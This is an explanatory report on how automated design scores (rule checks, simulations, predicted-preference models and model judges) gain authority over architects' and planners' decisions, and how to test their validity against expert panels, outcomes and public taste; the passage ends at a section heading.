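# Automated scoring and designers' judgment: who decides in AI-assisted design and planning

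## What design scores are and how they come to decide things

An automated score is a number, a ranking or a pass/fail recommendation that software gives to a design. Software now scores floor plans, street layouts, web pages and planning applications. In this report, "designers" are professionals who make or assess designs, including architects, planners, engineers and interface designers. When they disagree with a score, they have to decide what to do.

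A housing site in the Dutch town of Alkmaar shows how such a disagreement can arise. A developer wanted houses and apartments on a 7,000-square-metre lot, and Nagy, Villaggi and Benjamin built software to lay them out, described in *Generative Urban Design* (2018). The program drew streets, placed buildings and scored each layout on the developer's profit and on the solar energy that rooftop panels could collect. One layout packed in many homes and scored best on profit, but its large apartment building shaded the long row of houses next to it. Another scored best on solar energy but left much of the site under-used.

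Suppose the developer ranks layouts by profit, so the dense one comes first, but the architect prefers the sunny one. She dislikes the shade and the way cars and children would share the access road. Nagy and colleagues did not score comfort, safety or traffic, which they list as metrics for future work. She can overrule the ranking only if the developer has given the score limited authority, and whether she should depends on what the score measures and what she knows that it leaves out.

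### Four kinds of score

A rule check compares a model of a building with a written rule and returns a pass or a fail. In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models turn twelve rules, most from a residential building code, into short programs that run inside Revit, a common building-modelling software package. One rule requires stairs to be at least 36 inches wide. Its program reads the stair width from the model and checks it against that minimum. The staircase in the test house passed.

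Somebody has to interpret the rule even in a compliance check, the one kind of score that seems to leave nothing to argue about. The code sets a minimum width for the *required exit*, but the door-checking program checked every door in the house. It passed five and failed nine, including two under 16 inches wide that were probably cupboard doors rather than exits. Madireddy and colleagues also note that compliance checkers handle the qualitative parts of building codes poorly, such as aesthetics and how well a space functions.

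A simulation takes in geometry and physical conditions and gives out a physical quantity. For each roof at Alkmaar, the program traced 48 sun rays, sampled at 15-minute intervals on equinox and solstice dates, and counted those that reached the roof without hitting another building:

solar score = unblocked rays / sampled rays

A roof that 36 of the 48 rays reach scores 0.75, and the layout's score is the average over all its roofs. The profit score is selling prices minus costs, based on the developer's own figures. Commercial tools routinely make such calculations. Autodesk's *Forma Site Design* calculates hours of sun at points across the ground and the buildings, along with daylight potential and wind. For wind, it offers a rapid AI analysis as one of two methods. Structural scores work the same way. Designers at Autodesk scored candidates for an aircraft partition on weight and on how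 far the part would bend.

Some calculated scores are named after human qualities. The system in *Generative Design through Quality-Diversity Data Synthesis and Language Models* (2024) lays out apartment complexes on a grid of 375 tiles and scores them on the number of parks, the size of the largest park, total units, stored carbon and "privacy". Software can calculate all five from the plan, but the privacy score may not match what a resident would call privacy. This is a question of validity, the degree to which a score measures what people use it to judge.

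Scores of predicted human response come from models trained on people's reactions. Given a picture of a street or a screen, the model estimates how people would respond to it. The best-known training data for streets come from Place Pulse, which showed volunteers two Street View images at a time and asked, for instance, which looked safer. Its second version holds 1.17 million such choices over 110,988 images from 56 cities, according to *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026). A model trained on those choices can score streets that no volunteer saw, including streets that have not been built. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) lists scoring rendered proposals among the uses of these models. For web pages, the response is usually a click or a purchase, and the software tries to predict which of two versions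 would win an A/B test, in which a company shows each version to different visitors and compares what they do.

A model judge is a general language or vision-language model prompted to rate or compare designs. It needs no training on ratings of the kind of design it judges, so it is easy to set up. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) used a single prompt to get twelve scores from 0 to 10, on qualities ranging from "beautiful" to the condition of the pavement. Model judges can be inconsistent. *PerceptUI* (2026) cites a benchmark of A/B-tested interfaces on which current models' answers shifted with the position of the two options.

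One project can use several kinds of score. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to draw floor plans for apartment buildings. Rule checks tested whether the spaces overlapped, stayed inside the building's outline and filled it. A second score predicted which plan architects would prefer, based on 90,000 of their pairwise preferences. For the final evaluation, a model judge compared two rendered plans for the same outline twice, once in each order, and the team counted a tie if its answer changed. The judge agreed with the architects on 77.5% of about 10,000 pairs, a figure the next section examines more closely. Some plans from the large general-purpose models passed every rule check despite having badly connected corridors.

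### What designers' judgment consists of

At Alkmaar, the choices people made before the software scored anything shaped the outcome at least as much as the arithmetic did. In workshops with the developer, the team chose seven goals; Autodesk's *Generative Urban Design* (2019) mentions revenue, construction cost, solar gain, views and variety. They built the site's rules into the program as fixed limits, including a maximum of five floors in the south and three in the north. They made the developer's wish for at least nine houses and 3,100 square metres of apartments one more objective, so that the search could find layouts that missed that target but did well otherwise.

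Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, called this work problem setting. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* (1983), he gave the example of a road. Deciding which road to build means sorting out questions of geography, money and politics that are mixed together. Once that is settled, how best to build it may be a problem that engineers can solve with existing techniques. If the road then destroys a neighbourhood, they again face a situation in which their techniques can't define the problem.

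Aims also conflict, and someone has to weigh them. At Alkmaar, positions of the main avenue that gave more sun tended to give less profit. An optimiser can find the layouts on the Pareto front, but it cannot choose between them until somebody decides how much profit a given amount of sunlight is worth. A layout is on that front if no other layout does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Schön held that applied science cannot resolve a conflict of ends. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, went further on public policy, arguing that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. The scores let the client see roughly how much profit the extra sun would cost, but they don't settle whether it is worth it.

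Designers also draw on what they know about the place and the craft. An architect may know that one corner of a site floods, or that people already cut across the site to the station, when nobody thought to put either fact into the model. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning she can use it but can't spell it out. Schön noticed that professionals who take on messy problems describe their methods as experience, trial and error, intuition and muddling through. *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, an interview published by Bennett, describes designers forming new understandings of a problem as they make each move. If that is right, an architect may discover what matters about a site only halfway through drawing it, well after the workshop that fixed the goals.

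She also has to defend the layout to the client and the neighbours, and because her name is on the drawings, she is responsible if people hate living there.

Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, called the older design schools' knowledge "intellectually soft, intuitive, informal and cookbooky". As Schön tells it, Simon wanted a science of design modelled on optimisation, in which designers would turn ends into constraints and a utility function, turn means into variables, and solve the resulting problem. The Alkmaar software is quite close to that. Schön replied that the method works only on well-formed problems, which someone must first extract from a messy situation. In Alkmaar, the workshops did this. The software then produced 200 generations of 200 layouts each, or 40,000 site plans, too many for an architect to compare by hand.

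### Advisory, default and binding scores

What the architect who prefers the sunny layout can do depends on whether the score is advisory, default or binding. She may use or ignore an advisory score without giving reasons, so she can send the sunny layout to the client without mentioning the ranking. A default score stands unless the designer records a reason against it, so the dense layout goes forward unless she writes down, say, that the apartment building puts a row of houses in the shade. She cannot set aside a binding score. The dense layout goes forward, and she can only redraw the sunny one until it scores higher or persuade the developer to change what the software counts. An override is a designer's decision to go against a score, and only advisory and default scores allow one.

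The same kind of score can have different authority at different stages of a project. A stair-width check is advisory while the architect is sketching, but it may well be binding when she applies for a permit, because the building code it checks against is law.

People often say these systems have a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before a decision takes effect. The phrase does not specify how much authority the score has. If a manager must click "approve" before the top-ranked layout goes ahead but cannot choose another, the score is binding even though a human is in the loop.

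Formal authority over a design can also differ from control in practice, partly because scores narrow the options before anyone looks at a ranking. At Alkmaar, the team picked three high-scoring layouts to represent different strategies, and the client reviewed those and chose one. People made the final choice, but a layout that scored badly on both goals had little chance of reaching the client. Autodesk used the same approach for its Toronto office. Nagy, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Project Discover*, scored office layouts on six objectives and gave the designer visual tools for choosing among the results, in the hope that this would expand the designer's role. Autodesk's *Hands-on with Project Rediscover* (2020), a guide to a rebuilt version of the system, describes a search, steered by the scores, through thousands or perhaps millions of possible layouts. The guide also warns that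 the search struggles unless small changes to a layout produce small changes in its scores. This favours qualities that vary smoothly, and the guide concedes that the experience of space is hard to measure.

Scores also come to decide things when people are short of time. An architect can study three layouts properly in a free afternoon, but if she has thirty to review by Friday, she will probably go by the scores. The same goes for a planning officer who receives a recommendation with every application, as in the English case described later.

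Justification may matter more than time. An architect who follows the ranking doesn't have to explain why, but one who goes against it does, even where the official rule requires no reasons, because a client or a manager will eventually ask. She also risks more blame if she overrules the software and the sunny layout disappoints than if she follows it and the dense one does. A cautious person will therefore follow the score in cases where she thinks it is wrong, and an office full of cautious people will make much the same decisions as it would if the score were binding. Autodesk promotes its site-design software as a way to "justify design decisions with data". That is more useful to a designer whose choice the data support than to one whose reasons nobody has measured. This argument rests on incentives, and its force will vary a lot between offices.

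### Two opposed worries

Psychologists describe two ways people misjudge a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. It includes both acting on a wrong suggestion and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from a machine but accept the same advice from a person. People tend to forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a human's, so they may abandon an algorithm even when it makes fewer mistakes than a human.

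One worry about design scores is that they will displace expertise. The software scores only what it can measure, which leaves out, for example, a road where cars and children mix, and designers who mostly approve rankings may get worse at noticing such omissions. Schön described an earlier version of this problem. By the late 1960s analysts had built computer models for nearly every problem, including urban land use. The models proved useful in inventory control and logistics but generally failed in less clearly defined areas such as housing policy. Today's software is far more capable, but even with better predictions, people still have to decide what a housing scheme is for, and that question was a large part of the difficulty with the earlier models.

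The opposite worry is that experts will trust their own judgment when the score is more accurate. No one can judge by eye how many of 48 sun rays reach each roof on a crowded site, and an architect who trusts her instinct over that count will be wrong more often. Nagy and colleagues complain that conventional urban design makes designers rely on intuition and prior experience, which can keep them from finding new solutions. People who don't want their judgments checked can also appeal to tacit knowledge, since what they call "experience" may be real insight or just habit. Schön himself saw professionals ignore information that did not fit their categories and protect their confidence in ways that harmed their clients, although several of his examples were technical analysts defending their models.

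One of the two worries calls for more room to override the score and the other for less, but the same decision can raise both. When the architect submits the sunny layout against the ranking, one colleague may think the architect saw something the software missed, while another may think the architect just dislikes losing to a program. To know which colleague is right, the developer needs evidence of how well the score and the architect each predict what it will be like to live there.

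## Testing what a score measures

A developer can test a score much as a firm would test a new surveyor, by giving it cases that someone has already settled and seeing how often it gets them right. The test runs in this order:

1. State the decision that the score will inform.
2. Collect past designs with known outcomes, or have experts compare designs blind.
3. Measure how often the score agrees with those outcomes or comparisons.
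4. Measure how often the experts agree with each other on the same designs.
5. Look for systematic errors, meaning errors that lean one way.
6. Repeat the test for each type of project and after each update to the software.

### The decision and the test cases

How well a score does in a test can depend on how the decision is worded. For *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) had 194 people with professional experience in design, web development or related work compare websites made by ten AI tools. The researchers asked them, "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" They avoided asking which site people liked more, because that invites personal taste. At Alkmaar, a score could do well on "Which layout will earn more?" and badly on "Which layout would residents rather live in?", even though both questions are about the same drawings.

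The best data for testing a score comes from schemes whose outcomes are known. A firm that has built forty housing schemes can score the original drawings and compare the scores with sales, complaints and meter readings. But outcomes take years to appear, and they exist only for schemes that were built. If the firm's architects rejected every badly shaded layout, the firm can't tell from its records whether the score would have flagged one.

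For qualities such as the feel of a street or the clarity of a plan, the firm will usually have to fall back on expert comparisons. Jung and colleagues asked experts to compare sites in pairs because ratings on a scale are noisy, and one designer may give a 6 to work that another would give an 8. The experts had to view both sites in full before voting, didn't know which tool had made each one, and saw them in random left-right order. The study collected 4,075 votes this way.

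The software must also be blind to the human judges' assessments. In *ChatGPT as a Jury*, ChatGPT scored entries to a national architectural competition on six themes, once with the jury's reports and once without them. With the reports, its scores correlated with the jury's at about 0.87. Without them, the rankings shifted. The 0.87 correlation is weak evidence that ChatGPT can judge architecture, because the reports contained the jury's assessments. A firm that tests a model judge on famous competition winners runs a similar risk, because the model's training data may include writing about them.

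Position and file names can also reveal the answer. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, measured a position skew of 0.916 in their pairs before they randomised the sides, so a judge that always picked the favoured side would have scored about 92%. Randomising brought the split to roughly half and half. They also scrubbed the file names and used only choices by panels of at least three experts as the reference.

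### Agreement and the human ceiling

Suppose a panel of architects compares 100 pairs of housing layouts, and a model judge picks the same layout as the panel in 75 of them. The pairs are balanced, so guessing would match the panel half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

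Kappa matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If experts would pass 90 of 100 applications and the software passes 90 at random, the two will agree 82% of the time on average, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If a vendor reports 85% agreement on such applications, kappa is only about 0.17, and the software is little better than chance at identifying which applications to refuse.

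With only 100 pairs, chance can also shift the result considerably. The 95% confidence interval around 75% runs from about 66% to 84%. With 400 pairs, it would still run from about 71% to 79%.

Whether 75 is a good result depends on how often the experts agree with each other. If two architects match on only 78 of the 100 pairs, a judge that matches on 75 looks close to the human ceiling, the level of agreement among experts. This comparison slightly favors the judge, though, because a panel's pooled answer is steadier than any single architect's, and an architect will usually match a panel more often than she matches one colleague.

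A simple model shows how much this matters. Assume that each pair has a right answer and that each architect finds it independently with probability q. Two architects agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.78, which gives q ≈ 0.87

A majority of three such architects would be right about 96% of the time, and a fourth architect would match that majority on about 84 pairs. If the panel in the example has three members, the judge's 75 should be compared with that 84, which puts it nine points behind a human colleague. The ceiling isn't a real limit in this model, because a judge that always found the right answer would match the panel on 96 pairs, well above the number on which two architects agree.

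Something like this may have happened in a test of website similarity. In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) showed three reviewers 100 cases, each with two pairs of interface designs, and asked which pair was more alike. The reviewers agreed with each other 85.0% of the time on average. The best single model judge, Grok 4.6, matched their pooled choice 88.5% of the time. The two figures come from somewhat different sets of cases, so the 3.5-point gap means little, but the judge matched the pooled choice about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other.

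Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues reported that their floor-plan judge agreed with architects' preferences 77.5% of the time. On balanced pairs without ties, that would correspond to a kappa of 0.55. They inferred the preferences from architects' corrections to plans, so the test mostly shows that the judge can distinguish an architect's version from a model's. Choosing between two competent schemes is probably harder. It's also hard to say whether 77.5% is poor or close to the best possible without knowing how often two architects would agree on the same pairs. The team did avoid the serious mistake of evaluating their floor-plan model with the learned preference score it was trained to increase, and used a separate judge instead.

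None of these figures establishes validity, because a judge and a panel can agree and both be wrong. For example, both may like a rendering of a deep, quiet-looking courtyard, but residents may find the courtyard dark and never use it. Agreement with experts is good evidence of validity only when the experts are good at predicting the outcome in question.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who held that expert intuition is reliable when the world is regular and experts get to practice with feedback. Architects get plenty of feedback on whether a client likes a drawing but often much less on whether a courtyard is pleasant ten years later, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the courtyard than about the client's reaction.

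Testing can also favour scores. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite a long line of research, starting with the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which simple mechanical rules often beat unstructured expert judgment. If a score predicts later complaints better than a panel does, the developer should trust the score on complaints when the two disagree.

### Errors that an average hides

In *TO-Agents*, Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026) tested a model judge on two engineering designs, a phone stand and a cantilever beam (a beam fixed at one end). Their software decides where material should go in a part, and the designer had asked for a branching, tree-like structure. The judge and four human reviewers rated each version for branching from 1 to 5. Each task had ten runs of five versions, which gave 200 pairs of human and machine scores.

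The judge's mean score was close to the reviewers' for both the phone stand (3.04 against 3.15) and the beam (3.00 against 2.97). But it agreed with them less on individual designs than they agreed with each other. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.138 for the phone stand and −0.062 for the beam, while pairs of human reviewers reached 0.24 to 0.58 and 0.22 to 0.32. The judge gave mostly middling scores, with 89% of its ratings between 2 and 4. The reviewers were more willing to give a bad structure a low score. On the beam, the most common combination was a 2 from a reviewer and a 3 from the judge.

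Ordinary kappa is a strict measure on a five-point scale, because it treats a 2 against a 3 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. On the beam, 68% of the judge's scores were within one point of the reviewer's. Stewart and colleagues conclude that the judge is useful for steering a search, and the averages support that for the phone stand. But the judge would be a poor way to reject individual designs. It was also Gemma-3-27B, a small open model, so its low kappa is a weak guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would do. Mean scores could still conceal poor agreement on individual designs with any model, as they did here.

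Scores are also less reliable when the differences between them are small. *AutoDesign* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that turns academic papers into conference posters, and a benchmark, PosterBench, that scores posters out of 100. The benchmark combines rule checks, such as whether text overflows its box, with ratings from a model judge. Eleven volunteers then compared pairs of posters without knowing which system had made them, and gave 933 judgments.

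The correlation between a poster's score and its popularity with the volunteers was 0.34. That is positive but low, and it means the score accounts for about 12% of the variation in popularity. The size of the score gap made a big difference:

| Gap between two posters' scores | How often people preferred the higher-scoring one |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 points | 51.9% |
| 20 points or more | 74.4% |

Picking the better of two schemes by a three-point lead is therefore little better than chance. An office that uses such a score to rank thirty schemes should treat adjacent schemes as tied. It can run the same analysis on its own data to find out how large a gap must be to indicate a real difference.

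Luo and colleagues argue that the score shouldn't simply copy people's preferences, because it also covers matters such as whether the poster is faithful to the paper. That's fair, since a volunteer making a quick choice is unlikely to check the numbers. But it doesn't fully explain why volunteers preferred AutoDesign's posters to those of a rival system, Claude Design, 67.6% of the time (counting ties as half), even though Claude Design's posters had a higher average score for aesthetics. Perhaps the volunteers cared more about readability, where AutoDesign scored higher, or perhaps the aesthetics score doesn't measure what attracts people to a poster. In either case, the total score's agreement with people's preferences doesn't show that each component score agrees with them too.

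A score should also improve when someone deliberately makes a design better and worsen when they make it worse, which can be tested without a panel. Rusia and colleagues edited interface designs in three steps, either towards a fixed reference design or away from the original, and checked whether the similarity score rose or fell accordingly at every step. Grok 4.6, which had agreed best with the reviewers, got 15 of the 18 sequences right, but its scores stalled or reversed on the other three. A purpose-built metric that compares the pages section by section got all 18 right, although it had matched the reviewers only 82.5% of the time. Rusia and colleagues chose this metric for their benchmark.

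That choice is reasonable, but the comparison somewhat favored the metric because the researchers had used those same sequences and reviewer choices to configure it. The better evidence for the metric comes from a separate set of 100 pairs that they didn't use to design it. Given one pair that people called distinct and another that they called a rehash, the metric ranks the two correctly 85% of the time. All the researchers work for Kombai, a company that sells AI tools for interface design, which is another reason to give the separate set more weight.

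An architect could run a similar test on the Alkmaar software in an afternoon by lowering the apartment building one floor at a time and checking that the solar score of the houses behind it never falls. If the score does fall, something is wrong with it, however well it agrees with experts on average.

Errors can also favour one kind of design or one maker. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) reports a test of an automated judge that decides whether two images show the same subject. Two designers agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.931), and on the 99 pairs where they agreed, the judge also matched them closely (kappa 0.887). Leaving out the disputed pairs makes the task easier, but the result is still strong. However, the judge's errors varied with the system that had produced the images. For two systems, it found the same subject 2.9 percentage points more often than the designers did.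 For a third, JarvisHub, the difference was 14.3 points. An office could check in the same way whether its judge scores glossy renderings more generously than plain ones, or the office's own past work more generously than a competitor's.

### Benchmarks without a panel

Some benchmarks rely on model judges without checking them against designers. For *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging, books and other work, and had six image models respond to each one. In a blind evaluation, GPT-6.1 Sol scored the new images and the award winners on five qualities. One image model, ArtArk, scored higher on average than the award winners, by 79.6 to 78.3 on posters and by 80.7 to 80.3 on the other work. All six image models fell short on originality.

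When a model judge scores a generated image above a work that won an award from a professional jury, either the image is better or the score measures something different from what the jury valued. For one advertisement for domain names, the judge gave the award winner 65 and ArtArk's version 87. Blind comparisons by designers could help show which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues relied on the model judge because designers' evaluations are subjective and costly, but they suggest such evaluations as future work.

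The setup may also put the award winners at a disadvantage. The judge received only the first image on each work's official page, which for a book or a spatial design might show a single detail. The ranking also depends on the weight given to originality, which counts for 30% of the total. The award winners would come out ahead if it counted for more than about 43% on posters, or 36% on the other work. The paper's code is in a repository under the name ArtArk-AI, which is a good reason for an outside check before relying on the ranking.

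Chen and colleagues cite Samuel Messick's view of validity, in which each interpretation of a score needs its own evidence. By that standard, there is support for saying that GPT-6.1 Sol rated these images higher on these five qualities, but not yet for saying that they are better designs.

Jung and colleagues, by contrast, left automated scores out of their main results. They noted that common measures of image quality can contradict human preferences, especially for design-heavy images. They also noted that software can predict ratings of web pages well on the data it learned from, with a correlation of about 0.85 in one case, and still rank designs badly elsewhere. These are good reasons to distrust an untested score but weaker reasons to distrust a tested one, and most of the measures they had in mind are older and cruder than a current model judge. Expert votes have limits too, and Jung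 and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's taste may be culturally specific and may not match the public's.

### New projects and new versions

A model that scores one kind of project well may not score another kind well. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), every model agreed with people more on photographs of streets than on synthetic renderings. This is a problem for planning, because a proposed street usually exists only as a rendering. Models also tended to agree with people more on the qualities where people agreed with each other. An office should therefore report agreement separately for each quality and each type of image, because a single average may combine a reliable score for greenery, for example, with a nearly useless one for atmosphere.

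How a score is built affects how easy it is to test what it measures. *Synthetic Interpretations* (2025), a paper from the eCAADe conference on computer-aided architectural design, compared two scoring methods for architecture with expert evaluations. One uses image models to score each criterion in its context. The other trains a neural network on annotated designs to score several criteria together, and produces heatmaps of the parts of the image that most influenced the result. When each criterion has its own score, a tester can find, for example, that the scores match architects' judgments on structure but not on the relation to the site. If a heatmap highlights the sky, the score may depend on the weather shown in the rendering.

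A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so a consistent score isn't necessarily accurate. Vendors sometimes offer consistency as a sign of quality, and it is easy to measure by running the same design through the model ten times and checking whether the answer changes. A score that changes from run to run is a problem, but *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (2026) found that more stable models weren't necessarily closer to experts. The study compared three models with people who had architectural expertise, on questions about housing in street-view images. All three correlated with the experts above 0.78, though that comparison covered only 25 images.

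Test cases are worth keeping because a vendor may replace the model behind a score, changing its judgments while the name and interface stay the same. An office that has saved its pairs can rerun them the same day. Goldfarb and colleagues, whose company Forum AI builds automated judges, keep about 65% of their test set fixed to compare results over time, and refresh the rest. They keep the set private so that vendors can't tune their products to it. They also fix the experts' standards before adjusting the judge, so that they don't end up redefining a good answer as whatever the judge gives. They tested this procedure on news reporting rather than design, but it doesn't depend on the subject.

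### Rule checks: false passes and false failures

For a rule check, one accuracy figure isn't enough. A false pass lets through a design that breaks the rule, and a false failure stops one that complies. Suppose a checker makes 1,000 checks on designs that experienced building officials have already reviewed, with these results:

| | Checker passes it | Checker fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Design complies | 912 | 38 |
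| Design breaks the rule | 5 | 45 |

The checker is right 95.7% of the time, but software that passed every design would be right 95% of the time. The checker's error rates are more useful than its overall accuracy. It misses 10% of violations and wrongly fails 4% of compliant designs. Because compliant designs are so much more common, 38 of the 83 designs it fails, or 46%, are compliant.

A false failure is annoying, but the architect will protest, and an official will open the drawing and find the mistake. A false pass may go unnoticed until someone tries to get out of the building in a fire, because people rarely examine what the software has approved. Anyone who tests a checker only by looking into complaints will miss the false passes. The test should include a random sample of the passes and some planted violations, such as a stair narrowed to 34 inches in an otherwise compliant building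 model.

The two probable cupboard doors that Madireddy and colleagues' program failed look like false failures, because the program measured them correctly but the rule probably didn't cover them. A program that skips cupboards could make the reverse mistake. If the person who drew the model labelled an exit as a cupboard, the program would pass the house without checking that door.

Published figures often combine the two errors. Jung and colleagues mention FrontendBench, whose automated tests of interface behaviour agreed with experts 90.45% of the time, but a reader can't tell from that number alone whether the tests were too strict or too lax. Transcription errors add to the problem. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* used software to transcribe text before checking it against constraints, and the software's kappa with people was 0.92, compared with 0.98 between two people. That is very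 good, but if the misread character is part of a dimension, the rule check will be wrong even if the rule is well written.

### Simulations and measured energy use

A simulation can solve its equations correctly and still be far off in predicting how the finished building will perform. In the best-known example, the energy performance gap, a building's metered energy use differs from the calculated figure and is often higher.

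Part of the gap arises because calculations made for building regulations typically cover only heating, cooling, hot water, ventilation and lighting, while the meter also records the energy used by computers, kitchens, lifts and everything else people plug in. Another part comes from assumptions about use. A designer might model an office as empty by six in the evening and heated to 20 degrees, when people actually stay until nine and set the heating to 23. Builders may also leave gaps in the insulation, and the heating controls may be poorly adjusted. The weather also differs from the standard year used in the software.

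Suppose a calculation predicts that a building will use 100 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year, and the meters show 160. If equipment the calculation never covered accounts for 30 of the extra 60, and longer opening hours for 20, only 10 are left for leaks, controls and errors in the physics. The simulation may be a decent guide to the building's walls and windows even though its total is badly wrong as a forecast of the bill. An architect choosing between two façades mostly needs to know how well the simulation models the walls and windows, while an owner signing a contract based on the bill needs to know how close the predicted total is to the metered one.

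A firm can test a simulation by comparing its predictions with meter readings from buildings the firm has already finished, checking both the average error and the spread. If every building uses about 40% more energy than predicted, the firm can correct for that, and the ranking of designs will mostly stay the same. No single correction will work if some buildings use twice the prediction and others 20% less. The ranking can also be wrong when designs differ in how much they depend on what occupants do. A design that stays cool only if residents close the blinds each morning may score better in the simulation than a simpler one but get hotter in an actual summer.

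The solar score at Alkmaar would need a test of this kind. Its ray count is a reasonable proxy for the energy that panels could collect, but it doesn't measure electricity. Comparing the count with readings from panels on existing roofs nearby would show how closely it tracks the electricity they produce. The ray count may well be good enough for choosing between layouts on the same site, but it isn't good enough for promising a buyer a certain electricity bill.

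### When a score may be more than advisory

An advisory score can be fairly weak and still be useful, since the designer can ignore it. If a score takes effect by default or is binding, its mistakes become decisions unless somebody stops them, so the developer should set the scorer's pass mark before seeing the results. *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, for example, requires a judge to reach a kappa of at least 0.60 and raw agreement of at least 85%. Using both thresholds is sensible because which one is stricter depends on the mix of answers. On balanced pairs, 85% agreement means a kappa of 0.70, so the raw threshold is harder to meet. Where 90% of cases have the same answer, the kappa threshold is stricter, since a kappa of 0.60 requires about 93% agreement.

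That pass mark was set for narrow questions on which designers almost always agreed, and it would be a mistake to use it everywhere. For the beam structures in *TO-Agents*, the human reviewers' agreement with each other reached a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.32. They would miss a pass mark of 0.60 themselves, and no judge could be expected to reach it with each of them. When experts agree this little, there is a case for not giving much authority to any single verdict, whether it comes from a person or from software.

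A better standard for a default score is the performance of the person whose judgment it would replace. On blind cases from the same type of project, the score should match the panel about as often as another qualified architect would, or predict outcomes at least as well as that architect. The low end of the interval should meet this standard, which will usually take several hundred pairs rather than one hundred. The test should also establish how large a difference between scores must be before it counts, and the score should pass the step-by-step edits and show no strong bias towards one kind of design. If the score meets all these conditions, it is hard to justify not letting it stand by default, because the alternative is a person who makes at least as many mistakes and costs more.

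A binding score needs more support than agreement with experts, because the designer can't correct it when it's wrong. There should also be evidence from outcomes or, for a rule check, separate rates of false passes and false failures that the people responsible for the building have reviewed and accepted.

Even then, the evidence covers only what the score measures. Suppose the developer at Alkmaar checks the profit score against ten years of sales and the solar score against panels on nearby roofs, and both prove more accurate than the architect's estimates. The architect should then stop disputing the scores for profit and sunlight. But neither test covered cars and children sharing the access road, so the developer still has only the architect's judgment to rely on there.

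## Choosing whose judgment the score should match

A developer who wants software to score how pleasant a street looks must first choose whose answers it should reproduce. Architects and residents could each compare the same hundred pairs of street views. If the software then matches the architects on 80 pairs and the residents on 55, it models the architects' taste fairly well but the residents' taste poorly. Comparing another thousand pairs would make both figures more precise, but the developer would still have to decide which one matters. That decision depends on values, specifically on whom the street is for and who is entitled to shape it.

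Part of the dispute is factual, though. An architect may say that the score should match her judgment because she knows what residents will like, and psychologists have tested whether architects do know this.

### How far architects and the public disagree

In *Architects Predict Lay Evaluations of Large Contemporary Buildings*, Brown and Gifford (2001) used ratings of 42 large buildings from the 1980s and 1990s, on a scale from 1 ("terrible architecture") to 10 ("excellent architecture"). Eight architects and 27 laypeople had given their own ratings. Another 25 architects, who averaged 22 years in practice, tried to predict how a typical non-architect would rate each building.

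The architects' own ratings correlated at only 0.14 with the public's. Other architects, who tried to predict the public's ratings, did barely better, at 0.16. Their predictions correlated much more strongly, at 0.74, with the first group's own ratings. They did foresee that the public would rate the buildings higher overall, predicting an average of 5.37, close to the actual 5.55, while the architects who answered for themselves gave an average of 4.11. But they were poor at predicting which buildings the public would like.

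| Building | Architects' own rating | Other architects' prediction of the public's rating | Public's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney headquarters, Burbank | 2.44 | 2.44 | 7.26 |
| Chicago Bar Association | 2.44 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Bank of China Tower, Hong Kong | 7.33 | 6.24 | 7.67 |

Individual architects' accuracy ranged from a correlation of −0.31 to 0.47, and those with more experience were no more accurate. A firm that wants an architect to speak for residents should therefore test her predictions rather than rely on her seniority.

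The study was small, and all the architects worked in one Canadian city. With only 42 buildings, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true one of about 0.4. But other research is consistent with its result. *Design review and public preferences* (Stamps and Nasar, 1997) confirmed earlier findings that the public dislikes modern or atypical styles and prefers popular or traditional ones. *Decoding modern architecture* (Gifford et al., 2000) and *Why architects and laypersons judge buildings differently* (Gifford, Hine and colleagues, 2002) examined 59 physical features of the 42 buildings to find out why architects and laypeople disagree. They concluded that the two groups judge buildings differently because they read different qualities into the same features.

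Experts and laypeople do agree on some qualities of buildings. Brown and Gifford list Hubbard's *Conflicting interpretations of architecture* (1996) among the studies that found such agreement. Hubbard asked planners, planning students and members of the public to sort 15 contemporary buildings by their own criteria. *Unpopular Taste* (2019), a doctoral thesis, traces the divide between experts and laypeople to differences in knowledge, values and ways of evaluating, and concludes that some of the divide is inevitable.

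"The public" is also an average. Brown and Gifford report agreement of 0.85 among the laypeople, but that figure is the reliability of all 27 ratings averaged together. If the average of k people has reliability R, the expected correlation between any two of them is:

R / (k − (k − 1)R)

This gives about 0.17 for the laypeople and about 0.38 for the eight architects, whose average had a reliability of 0.83. A score could therefore match the public's average closely and still predict poorly what an individual resident will think of the building opposite.

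### The case for public taste

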